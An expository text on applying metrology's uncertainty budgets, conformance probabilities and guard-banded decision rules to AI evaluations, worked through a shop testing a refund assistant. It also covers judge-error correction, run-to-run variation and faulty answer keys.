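A result exactly at the limit always has a conformance probability of one half. T − y is then zero, and Φ(0) is 0.5 because a normal distribution has half its area on each side of its mean. A more precise test narrows the distribution but leaves it centred on the limit, so the probability does not change. If an assistant scores exactly 5 per cent against a limit of 5 per cent, the probability that its true value is within the limit is 50 per cent.

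### Simple acceptance and guard bands

Under simple acceptance, the shop passes the assistant if the measured rate is at or below the limit. This rule is also called shared risk, because both parties accept that a result near the limit may lead to the wrong decision up to half the time. UKAS considers the rule valid only with a cap on the uncertainty. In one of its examples, a vehicle passes if its measured weight is below 2,200 kg and the expanded uncertainty is no more than 100 kg. UKAS calls a decision "worthless" if nobody considers the uncertainty at any stage. A requirement that a model score at least 95 per cent on a benchmark is simple acceptance without the cap if it doesn't mention error bars.

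For tests that give a category instead of a number, UKAS suggests setting conditions on how the examiner works. Its example is a person who classifies smells and has to show 99.5 per cent reliability in a daily proficiency test. The shop could set a similar requirement for the judge that grades its refund cases.

Guarded acceptance sets the acceptance limit a guard band w below the tolerance limit T, so the assistant passes only if y ≤ T − w. JCGM describes w = 2u as a common choice. With this guard band, the chance of accepting something out of tolerance is at most 2.3 per cent, assuming a normal distribution.

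Guarded rejection sets the acceptance limit outside the tolerance limit, and is used when someone wants clear evidence before acting against another party. JCGM's example is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent of the measured speed. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is about 107 km/h or more.

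For the shop, with a limit of 5 per cent, an uncertainty of 1 point and guard bands of 2 points, the rules lead to different decisions on the same results:

| Rule | Highest measured rate that passes | Result of 4% | Result of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 5% | Pass | Fail |
| Guarded acceptance | 3% | Fail | Fail |
| Guarded rejection | 7% | Pass | Pass |

The choice between guarded acceptance and guarded rejection depends on who should have to prove their case. Before deployment, that is usually whoever wants to deploy the system, which favours guarded acceptance. If the shop later seeks compensation on the grounds that the assistant didn't meet the terms of the contract, guarded rejection is fairer to the developer.

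A rule can also allow for further testing. The shop could pass the assistant if its measured failure rate is at most 3 per cent, fail it if the rate is above 7 per cent, and test further in between. It should then pool the new results with the old ones. If the true failure rate is 5 per cent, each separate test has a 2.3 per cent chance of a pass, but a developer allowed ten separate tests has about a one in five chance of passing at least one.

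### Who pays for a wrong decision

Passing a system that is out of tolerance usually hurts the people who rely on it, so JCGM calls the probability of this error the consumer's risk. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting one that is within tolerance, which usually hurts its maker. If p is the probability that a particular system is within tolerance, the consumer's risk is 1 − p if the system has passed, and the producer's risk is p if it has failed.

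Moving the acceptance limit to reduce one risk increases the other. Under guarded acceptance, the shop rejects an assistant with a measured rate of 4 per cent, although it has an 84 per cent probability of being within tolerance. Whether that is sensible depends on the loss from each kind of error. If a wrong acceptance causes a loss A and a wrong rejection causes a loss R, accepting has the lower expected loss when the conformance probability p is greater than A/(A + R). Requiring a conformance probability of 95 per cent therefore makes sense if a wrong acceptance causes 19 times the loss of a wrong rejection. Many people use 95 per cent out of habit, and could check that choice by considering whether they believe the ratio it implies.

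JCGM also defines average, or global, versions of these risks, for an item picked at random from a production process. In its example, a factory makes resistors that should be within 0.2 ohm of 1,500 ohms. Their actual values have a standard deviation of 0.12 ohm, and the inspection has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohm and a guard band of 0.02 ohm. Of every 100 resistors, 90 are good and 10 are bad. The inspection passes 83 of the good ones and one of the bad ones. This reduces the share of bad resistors shipped from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but 7 of the 16 rejected resistors are good.

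### From resistors to failure rates

JCGM wrote its guide mainly for items with one continuous property, such as electrical resistance. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2024) adapts the guide to the proportion of items that fail in a process or batch. This is the closest existing match to an AI failure rate. Each refund case is an item, and the measurement is the number of failures in a random sample.

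A normal distribution can be a poor description of a proportion near zero, because it gives some probability to negative failure rates. Göb and colleagues use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. Their prior, which describes what people know about the failure rate before the test, is a beta distribution with parameters a and b. If n cases then produce f failures, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters a + f and b + n − f. The conformance probability is the share of the updated distribution that lies below the limit.

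Suppose the assistant fails 16 of 400 cases, and the limit is still 5 per cent. A flat prior (a = b = 1), which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, gives a conformance probability of about 79 per cent. The normal formula would have given 85 per cent. One of the more optimistic priors that Göb and colleagues consider has a mean failure rate of 1.5 per cent and counts for about as much as 38 earlier cases. It raises the probability to about 90 per cent, so the choice of prior can matter. Göb and colleagues rule out arbitrary guesses and recommend estimating the prior from past samples or, if there are none, from structured interviews with experts.

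AI evaluators should be careful about borrowing industrial sampling plans. For a batch of 1,200 items and a quality limit of 4 per cent, a widely used ISO standard sets a sample size of 80 and allows up to 7 failures, which is 8.75 per cent of the sample. Göb and colleagues find that the consumer's risk is close to 1 for batches that only just pass under plans like this.

Their method assumes that the process is stable and the items are independent, and it includes only sampling uncertainty. An update to the model violates the first assumption, and the second fails when a single misreading of the policy affects many cases. The shop would also have to add uncertainty from grading errors and from differences between the test and actual use.

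### How small the uncertainty has to be

The required conformance probability determines the target uncertainty. Since Φ(1.645) is 0.95, a conformance probability of at least 95 per cent requires (T − y)/u to be at least 1.645, so

u ≤ (T − y)/1.645

The shop needs an expected value for y, perhaps from a small pilot. If it expects 3.7 per cent, the margin is 1.3 points and u can be at most 0.79 points. If sampling were the only source of uncertainty, about 570 cases would be enough. If grading and other sources contribute 0.5 points, sampling may contribute only √(0.79² − 0.5²) = 0.61 points, which takes about 950 cases. If the other sources alone reach 0.79 points, no number of cases is enough, and the shop has to improve the grading or find a better assistant.

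Even this target is too lenient for planning. If the true rate is 3.7 per cent, the assistant will fail about half of all tests because they will measure a higher rate. Göb and colleagues distinguish the probability of passing given a true failure rate, which is useful for designing a test, from the probability that the rate is acceptable given a result, which is useful once the result is in. To give an assistant with a true rate of 3.7 per cent a 95 per cent chance of passing, the shop has to divide the margin by 3.29, twice 1.645. This lowers the target to 0.40 points, which requires about 2,300 cases if sampling is the only source of uncertainty.

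*Setting and Using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement* (Bettencourt da Silva and Williams, 2015) is a guide to setting such targets, produced for Eurachem and CITAC, two organisations that promote reliable chemical analysis. The preferred target is one that a law or specification states outright, as an EU regulation does for lead and other contaminants in food. Failing that, an analyst can derive one from the legal or specified limits, the required performance of the method or the acceptable risk of a wrong decision. The lower-ranked options are the standards by which laboratories judge each other's results, studies of costs and benefits, the size of the change to be detected, and targets from similar problems.

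In their gold example, an alloy passes as 19.2 karat if its measured gold content is above 800 parts per thousand. To give an alloy with 805 parts a 99 per cent chance of passing, the uncertainty must be at most 5/2.33, or 2.1 parts, where 2.33 is the one-sided factor for 99 per cent. For quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, they suggest an expanded uncertainty of one eighth of the range. Bathing water should have a pH between 6 and 9, so the expanded uncertainty should be at most 0.38. That rule doesn't suit a failure rate, which needs only an upper limit.

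Their rule for detecting changes is more useful for AI. To distinguish two results with 99 per cent confidence, each needs a standard uncertainty of about the difference divided by 4.2. To show that an update has reduced a failure rate of about 4 per cent by one point, a developer would therefore need an uncertainty of 0.24 points for each version, which requires about 6,900 separate cases per version. Errors that affect both results equally cancel in the difference, so running both versions on the same cases should reduce that number.

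Bettencourt da Silva and Williams allow the estimated uncertainty to exceed the target by 20 to 30 per cent where no regulation or specification defines the target, because estimates of uncertainty are uncertain. The shop should be wary of this allowance, because if u is 30 per cent above the target, a conformance probability of 95 per cent falls to 90 per cent. Bettencourt da Silva and Williams also warn that people with no background in measurement tend to ask for unrealistically low uncertainties, and they expect the analyst to explain what is adequate.

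### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

Unlike AI evaluators, who can usually run more tests, the US nuclear weapons laboratories cannot run full tests because the country stopped test explosions in the early 1990s. They assess the stockpile with simulations, partial experiments, records of old tests and expert judgment, and organise the results in a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reports in *Plutonium Aging* (2026) that margins and uncertainties still inform the annual certification of the weapons.

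Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues explain the idea with a petrol engine in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (2005). The spark needs a minimum energy to ignite the fuel. Extra energy makes little difference well above that threshold, but a small drop close to it can stop the engine. The usual law for combining uncertainties assumes a straight-line relationship, so it no longer works near the threshold. Engineers look at the ratio M/U, where M is the margin between the expected energy and the threshold, and U is the uncertainty. The shop's assistant might have a similar threshold if it answers without order data whenever the lookup takes longer than ten seconds.

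If U is a standard uncertainty, M/U equals (T − y)/u, and a ratio of 1.645 means a conformance probability of 95 per cent. But the laboratories have not always defined M and U the same way. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from the margin before taking the ratio, and note that others don't. With a normal distribution, a ratio of 2 means 99.9 per cent if U is subtracted first and 97.7 per cent if it isn't. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* found no agreement on whether U stood for one standard deviation or two. GAO, the US government's audit office, had asked the three laboratories to document an agreed technical description, and has since closed that recommendation as implemented. Anyone who reports a margin for an AI system should define both M and U.

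Eardley and colleagues warn that a distribution with long tails needs a much larger ratio of margin to uncertainty. For the Lorentzian, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, the expected value has to be 6.3 widths from the limit to give a 95 per cent probability of meeting it, compared with 1.645 standard deviations for a normal distribution.

QMU has two features that would be useful in AI evaluation. It includes the uncertainty of the threshold, which JCGM leaves out. A shop that bases its limit on its staff's measured performance needs to include this uncertainty. Eardley and colleagues also point out that a change made to increase a margin can introduce new uncertainty. For example, an extra instruction in the scaffold may prevent one kind of mistake and cause another.

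The National Research Council judged QMU sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories had not identified all the thresholds that matter and that the method relied heavily on expert judgment. Weapons designers at least have physical theory and records of real explosions to check their models against. Even so, JASON calls statistical analyses of historical data not designed for the question at hand "multivariate, difficult, and risky", and asks for rigorous outside review. The same caution seems appropriate when using old benchmark results to predict an AI system's performance in a new job.

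### When there is no population of similar systems

The average risks in JCGM 106 are hard to apply to AI. The resistor factory can measure a large sample of its output and estimate how often it makes a bad resistor. The shop has plenty of refund cases but only one assistant. To calculate the average risk of approving a bad assistant, it would need to know how failure rates vary among the assistants it might have tested. Earlier versions and competing products give some idea, but they are few, they differ in important ways, and developers are probably more eager to publish good results than bad ones.

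The share of passing assistants that are bad can depend heavily on the missing figure, the share of all candidates that are bad. Suppose good candidates fail on 3 per cent of cases and bad ones on 6 per cent, the limit is 5 per cent, the test has an uncertainty of 1 point and the shop uses simple acceptance. If one candidate in ten is bad, 1.8 per cent of those that pass will be bad, but if half are bad, the figure rises to 14 per cent.

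JCGM partly answers this by calculating average risks from probability distributions rather than observed frequencies, so the many similar items need not exist. The shop can use a prior that expresses someone's judgment. But under JCGM the calculated risks should also agree on average with measured frequencies. That depends on the prior being right, which the shop cannot check with only one assistant.

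The National Research Council compares two situations in which any one device has a 90 per cent chance of working. In the first, 90 per cent of the devices work. In the second, the devices are practically identical, and there is 90 per cent confidence that they all work and a 10 per cent chance that none does. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent in the first situation but leaves it at 90 per cent in the second. Copies of an AI model resemble the identical devices. If a hundred shops install the same assistant for the same kind of work, a conformance probability of 95 per cent is closer to a 5 per cent chance that they all have a problem than to a prediction that about 95 of them will be within tolerance.

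An assessor can state the particular system's conformance probability under more than one prior and see whether the decision changes. With 16 failures in 400 cases, the flat prior gave 79 per cent and the optimistic one 90 per cent, so the assistant misses a 95 per cent requirement under both. With 64 failures in 1,600 cases, the same priors give 97 and 98 per cent, so it passes under both. More cases reduce the effect of the prior, but they do not correct for a judge that keeps making the same grading mistake.

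## Evaluating the uncertainty that comes from the test

The shop has a limit of 5 per cent, a decision rule and a target uncertainty, and can now test the assistant. It collects past refund cases, runs the assistant on them, and asks a judge to compare each outcome with the reference answer, which is the outcome recorded as correct. The score could have been different if the shop had picked other cases, if the assistant had handled the same cases differently, or if the judge had been stricter. Some reference answers may also be wrong.

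Whether something is a source of uncertainty depends on the measurand. The shop's measurand fixes the assistant's instructions, so the shop needn't allow for other wordings. It doesn't specify a judge, so the choice of judge and the wording of the judge's instructions both add uncertainty.

### The choice of items

An item is one task, question or case in a test. If the assistant fails 16 of 400 independent items, the formula for a proportion gives a standard uncertainty of 0.98 percentage points for the failure rate. Testing four times as many items would halve this uncertainty.

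The formula works badly for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, tend to understate uncertainty dramatically when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. If an assistant fails none of 50 cases, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. The beta distribution that follows from a flat prior is more sensible here, and leaves a 5 per cent chance that the failure rate is above 5.7 per cent.

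Related items also carry less information than independent ones. Suppose the 400 cases come from 100 customers with four cases each, and outcomes for the same customer have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large, and the uncertainty is 1.35 points. A tester who doesn't know the correlation can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole customers with replacement and measuring how much the score varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method, the cluster bootstrap, with 82 scientific papers in place of customers.

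Some benchmark publishers leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that MLE-bench and PaperBench report only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. The omission becomes visible when someone tests the same system on new items and the score falls outside the published interval.

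Uncertainty from items partly cancels when two systems take the same test, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, therefore compares models question by question. Suppose an update to the assistant fixes 2 per cent of cases and breaks 1 per cent that used to pass, so the failure rate falls from 4 to 3 per cent. The variance of the measured difference is 0.0299/n if both versions are tested on the same n cases, compared with 0.0675/n if each version is tested on n separate cases. At any level of confidence, using the same cases cuts the number needed per version by more than half.

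### Run-to-run variation

Language models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect of this randomness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects in which automated tests check each fix. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

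The scores still varied with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness. Rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way servers group requests cause tiny differences, which can grow. In one example, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

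Averaging k independent runs divides the variance from run-to-run differences by k. A single-run score already includes this variance, so adding it separately to that score's total uncertainty would count it twice. For example, one agent solved 34.4 per cent of 500 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The formula for a proportion gives a total uncertainty of 2.1 points for one run. If the problems are independent, the choice of problems contributes √(2.1² − 1.5²), or about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs would reduce the total only to about 1.6 points, because more runs on the same problems don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

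Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this much variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Those figures are for a fixed set of 500 problems, so they apply to benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy.

The tester should also choose a score that matches the number of attempts the system will be allowed in use. The same agent solved 52.9 per cent of problems at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent in all five. The average over single attempts is the right figure for the shop, because a customer with one refund case gets one attempt.

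Repeated runs can also vary more than simple models predict, which statisticians call overdispersion. The usual model of ability and difficulty assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and have a fixed chance of success. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, instead let the chance vary, using a beta-binomial distribution. If any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of successes in k runs is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. With ρ = 0.2, ten runs give about as much information as 3.6 independent ones.

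This model fitted much better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for systems that look for software security flaws. A tester can check for it by comparing the spread of repeated results with the spread the simpler model predicts.

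### Prompt wording

Two prompts that differ only in wording may give different scores. A tester can estimate this contribution to the uncertainty by running the test with several equally acceptable wordings and taking the standard deviation of the scores. Averaging over several wordings reduces the contribution, but adding test items doesn't. If the tester leaves it out of the budget, another team that words the same test differently may get a score well outside the stated interval.

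The wordings must all ask for the same thing. Messing tried several on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and four gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent. A fifth left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses broke off before reaching an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 per cent. Messing reasonably excluded that wording, because the higher figure would have reflected one faulty prompt.

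There seems to be no general rule for writing a good judge prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares 50 judge prompts on six features, such as whether the prompt tells the model it is an expert. None of them consistently improved agreement between judge models, so the shop will have to try several wordings on its own cases.

### Separating the contributions

If a tester changes the judge and the prompt at the same time, nobody can tell which change affected the score. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people, deals with this problem. It treats a score as one of many that equally acceptable conditions could have produced. Each kind of condition, such as the judge or the prompt, is called a facet. A G-study estimates how much each facet contributes to the variance, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict the uncertainty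 of a planned test.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the things being scored, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all of them. Absolute error is the relevant one for a tolerance limit, because a judge that is equally strict with every assistant may push them all above 5 per cent without changing which one is best.

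Messing applies the theory to AI tests under the name total evaluation error. It begins with a crossed pilot, in which the tester runs every item with every prompt wording, temperature and judge, and repeats each combination. The model for a single score is

Y = μ + i + v + t + j + iv + it + vt + ij + vj + e + r

where μ is the overall mean and i, v, t and j are the effects of the item, the prompt variant, the temperature and the judge. The paired letters are interactions. For example, ij is the additional strictness or leniency of one judge on one item. The term e covers more complicated interactions, and r is the variation between exact repeats. Standard statistical software can estimate the variance, σ², of each effect from the pilot.

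The projected uncertainty of the mean score, for a test at one temperature with N items, V prompt wordings, M judges and R repeats, is then

u² = σ²(i)/N + σ²(v)/V + σ²(j)/M + σ²(iv)/(NV) + σ²(it)/N + σ²(vt)/V + σ²(ij)/(NM) + σ²(vj)/(VM) + σ²(e)/(NVM) + σ²(r)/(NVMR)

The formula divides each component by the number of different values that the test averages over. Repeats reduce only the last term. More items reduce every term with N in its denominator, but not σ²(v)/V, σ²(j)/M, σ²(vt)/V or σ²(vj)/(VM).

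Messing first tried this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the non-profit that funded the work. Three judge models assessed 141 responses from four AI systems. Most responses were clearly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about borderline cases. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance, the interaction between item and judge for 16.7 per cent, and the interaction between prompt and judge for 12.4 per cent. Differences between items within a hazard category accounted for 20.8 per cent.

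In this test and another on political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small, so the full uncertainty was roughly two to three times the naive figure. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the standard error by only about 5 per cent more.

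On MMLU, by contrast, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2 per cent of the variance, and differences between subjects another 7.7 per cent. Asking each question three times wasted most of the budget. This design's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of a design based on the projection, which added questions until they ran out and then added prompt wordings.

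The pilot's figure of 43.8 per cent is rough, because a standard deviation from only three judges has a relative uncertainty of about 50 per cent. The main conclusion looks more robust, since the three judge-related terms still made up 68 to 83 per cent of the variance when Messing removed any one judge.

### Why more items can make an interval worse

Suppose the choice of judge contributes 0.5 points to the shop's uncertainty, and the shop uses one judge but leaves this line out. If the failure rate is 4 per cent, the naive 95 per cent interval performs as follows:

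| Cases | Naive uncertainty (points) | Full uncertainty (points) | Chance that the naive interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 92% |
| 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 83% |
| 6,400 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 61% |

More cases improve the estimate, but the naive interval shrinks faster than the real uncertainty. It converges on the score that this particular judge would give to an unlimited number of cases.

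Messing found the same effect on matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI responses. Naive 95 per cent intervals from one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78 per cent of the time.

Using the same judge to compare two systems cancels out the judge's strictness only if the judge is equally strict with both. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines the part of the variance that comes from some judges favouring some systems. Only adding judges reduces this part, and the paper points out that adding items does not help.

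An evaluation can use several judges at no extra cost by rotating them, as Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose in *CyclicJudge*. The first item goes to one judge, the second to another, and so on. They tested three models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that judges score from 1 to 10. With a single judge chosen at random, differences between judges accounted for over 94 per cent of the variance in each model's score. For the smallest model, the choice of judge contributed about 1.0 point of uncertainty, compared with 0.14 from the choice of questions. Rotating through all five judges cancels the differences between them but does not remove an error they all share, because Zhu and colleagues define each judge's bias relative to the panel's average.

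### Why the largest contribution differs between tests

Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, found that the judges added less variation to the scores than the systems being tested did. They put 120 expert questions about office documents to three chat products and collected three responses per question from each. A panel of three judge models graded every response three times. The standard deviation between sets of responses was 0.25 to 0.45 points, while repeated grading of the same responses varied by 0.15 to 0.18 points.

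The experiment used the same panel throughout, so it measured how consistently that panel repeated its verdicts, not how much another panel would have disagreed with it. That disagreement could be large, since any two of the judges reached the full panel's verdict on only 78 to 89 per cent of the claims they checked. The published intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

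| Test | Grading | Largest contribution measured | A contribution the design could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Three judge models decide whether a response is safe | Choice of judge | Mistakes that all three judges share |
| MMLU | Answer key | Choice of questions | Errors in the key |
| MT-Bench | Five judge models give scores from 1 to 10 | Choice of judge | Mistakes that all five judges share |
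| Office documents | A fixed panel checks specific claims | Variation between responses | Choice of panel |
| SWE-bench Verified | Automated tests | Variation between runs, the only source studied | Faults in the automated tests |

Each component's share of the uncertainty also depends on the tasks, the systems and the size of the test. Judges are less likely to disagree about whether a response contains a specific figure than about whether a refusal is firm enough. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the variance between repeated responses was 0.27 for a small model and 0.08 for GPT-5.2. The size of the test matters because each component has its own divisor. With one judge and thousands of items, even a small difference between judges can account for most of the uncertainty.

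The shop therefore can't use these percentages and needs to run its own pilot. A pilot with 50 cases, three judges, three judge prompts and two repeats would take 900 gradings. At a failure rate of 4 per cent, 50 random cases would include only about two failures, so it would be sensible to add more failed and borderline cases and then adjust the results for how often such cases actually occur.

### Judge errors that do not average out

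A crossed pilot measures how much scores vary, so it doesn't reveal an error that stays the same. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the order. A judge that always approves confident but wrong replies has a similar problem.

A property of a judge, such as strictness, can count as random variation or as bias. Before the shop chooses a judge, it can express the spread in strictness among the candidates as a standard deviation. After it chooses one, that judge's strictness shifts every score in the same direction.

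*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proves that this bias does not shrink with more answers or more calls to the judge. The bias can be very large. In Mouzouni's experiments, a judge model that assessed each answer once approved 38 to 94 per cent of the incorrect answers.

Asking the judge again does not reveal its error rate either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes attempts to estimate error rates from repeated verdicts without human labels. Intervals for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings when the statistical model treated the verdicts as independent. Intervals from a model that allowed for correlated verdicts contained that value in 31 settings.

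### Correcting the failure rate

People can measure a judge's bias by grading some of the same cases themselves. This calibration sample gives the judge's sensitivity (se), the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity (sp), the share of real successes it passes. Let p be the true failure rate and q the failure rate the judge reports.

The judge flags a case in two situations. Either the case failed and the judge noticed, which has probability p × se, or the case succeeded and the judge was wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − sp). Adding these gives

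q = p × se + (1 − p)(1 − sp) = p(se + sp − 1) + 1 − sp

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + sp − 1)/(se + sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models used as judges. The denominator, J = se + sp − 1, measures the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags successes at the same rate as failures.

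The sensitivity coefficients are the partial derivatives of p:

∂p/∂q = 1/J

∂p/∂sp = (1 − p)/J

∂p/∂se = −p/J

If the three estimates are independent, the law of propagation gives

u²(p) = [u²(q) + (1 − p)² u²(sp) + p² u²(se)]/J²

Suppose the shop's judge flags 110 of 2,000 cases. In the calibration sample, it passed 392 of 400 real successes and flagged 90 of 100 real failures, so J is 0.88.

| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty (points) | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (points) |
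|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the judge reports, q | 5.5% | 0.51 | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| Specificity, sp | 98% | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity, se | 90% | 3.00 | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Corrected failure rate, p | 4.0% | | | 0.97 |

Under simple acceptance, the judge's raw figure of 5.5 per cent would fail the 5 per cent limit, but the corrected figure of 4.0 per cent would pass, with a conformance probability of about 85 per cent. The raw figure is too high here because false alarms among the many successes outnumber the missed failures. With this judge, an uncorrected test overstates the failure rate of any assistant whose true rate is below 16.7 per cent and understates it for any assistant above that.

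Specificity contributes the most uncertainty, although the shop knows it more precisely than sensitivity. Nearly all cases are successes, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. Judging more cases alone could not reduce the total uncertainty below 0.78 points. Labelling 1,600 real successes instead of 400 would reduce it from 0.97 to 0.71 points.

In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals based on the corrected rate contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, while naive intervals almost never did. But the correction doesn't always make a judge worth using. If people graded 500 random refund cases and the shop ignored the judge, the uncertainty would be 0.88 points, less than the 0.97 with the judge. At a failure rate of 4 per cent, by Lee and colleagues' condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 96.6 per cent on both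 to beat the same number of human labels. None of the seven judge models they assessed on Chatbot Arena reached the level required on that benchmark, although one reached the level required on an easier benchmark.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the calibration sample and in the test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this assumption can fail. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. Using one model's calibration for both can make the worse model appear better, with a misleadingly narrow interval. Dividing by a small J magnifies the mismatch. The shop should recalibrate when it updates the assistant, because an unnoticed fall in specificity from 98 to 97 per cent would make the corrected failure rate 1.1 points too high.

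An alternative is to have people grade a random sample of the assistant's actual cases, work out the average difference between their verdicts and the judge's, and add that difference to the judge's overall rate. Fiedler found that a refined version of this method, PPI++, remained much more stable with poor judges. For the shop, the simple version with 500 labels would give an uncertainty of about 0.85 points, hardly better than using the human labels alone.

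### Errors in the reference answers

Human labels and answer keys can be wrong too. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review questions that models had apparently failed on six benchmarks, and separated real model errors from grading errors and faulty questions or reference answers. In three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only 4 of 152 apparent failures were real model errors. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal.

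After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The reviewers also checked only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong. They therefore couldn't find cases in which the model matched a wrong answer key, so their audit could raise the score but not lower it. The comparison is more reliable for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, because the reviewers kept 49 of its 50 questions and used the same grading method before and after. They repaired 29 questions, and the score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent.

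Errors in a key can also raise a system's score. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that about 10.5 per cent of the labels in RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, are wrong. A system that classified every document correctly would therefore score about 89.5 per cent. A system that scores 98.8 per cent reproduces most of the wrong labels, perhaps partly because about a third of the test pages have near-duplicates in the training data. Two signs of a faulty key are implausibly high scores and experts who repeatedly agree with answers that the key counts as wrong.

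Adding test items from the same source doesn't reduce the error from wrong reference answers, because the new items contain wrong answers at the same rate. The shop needs to recheck a random sample of its reference answers, including those for cases the assistant passed. Suppose it rechecks 200 and finds 4 wrong, and the assistant had paid the correct amount in all four. The measured failure rate is then about 2 points too high, and the uncertainty of that correction is 1.0 point, as large as the sampling uncertainty of the original 400-case test. If the people who calibrated the judge used the refund policy itself, not the recorded answers, the judge's sensitivity and specificity already include the effect of wrong references, and giving those errors their own line in the budget would count them twice.

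## Evaluating the uncertainty that comes from scaffold and tools

The same model can score differently in different scaffolds. Whether this adds uncertainty to the shop's result depends on what the shop knows about the scaffold it will use.

### When the scaffold belongs in the budget

The shop's measurand specifies one scaffold. If the shop tests the assistant in that scaffold and deploys it unchanged, the scaffold needs no line in the budget.

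Sometimes the only large test used a different scaffold from the shop's, such as the developer's own. The difference is a systematic effect, so the shop should correct for it and include the correction's uncertainty in the budget. The correction has to be measured on the same model, because the effect of the scaffold varies between models. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested five models on 656 cases, most of which require an agent to investigate before it issues a refund, updates a record or decides not to act. They ran each model three times in its own family's scaffold and three times in a simpler shared one. Four models did better in their family's scaffold, by 2.1 to 5.5 percentage points, but GLM-5.2 did 3.3 points worse. The average advantage across the five was 2.5 points, but using it to correct a sixth model's result would introduce a standard uncertainty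 of about 3.8 points.

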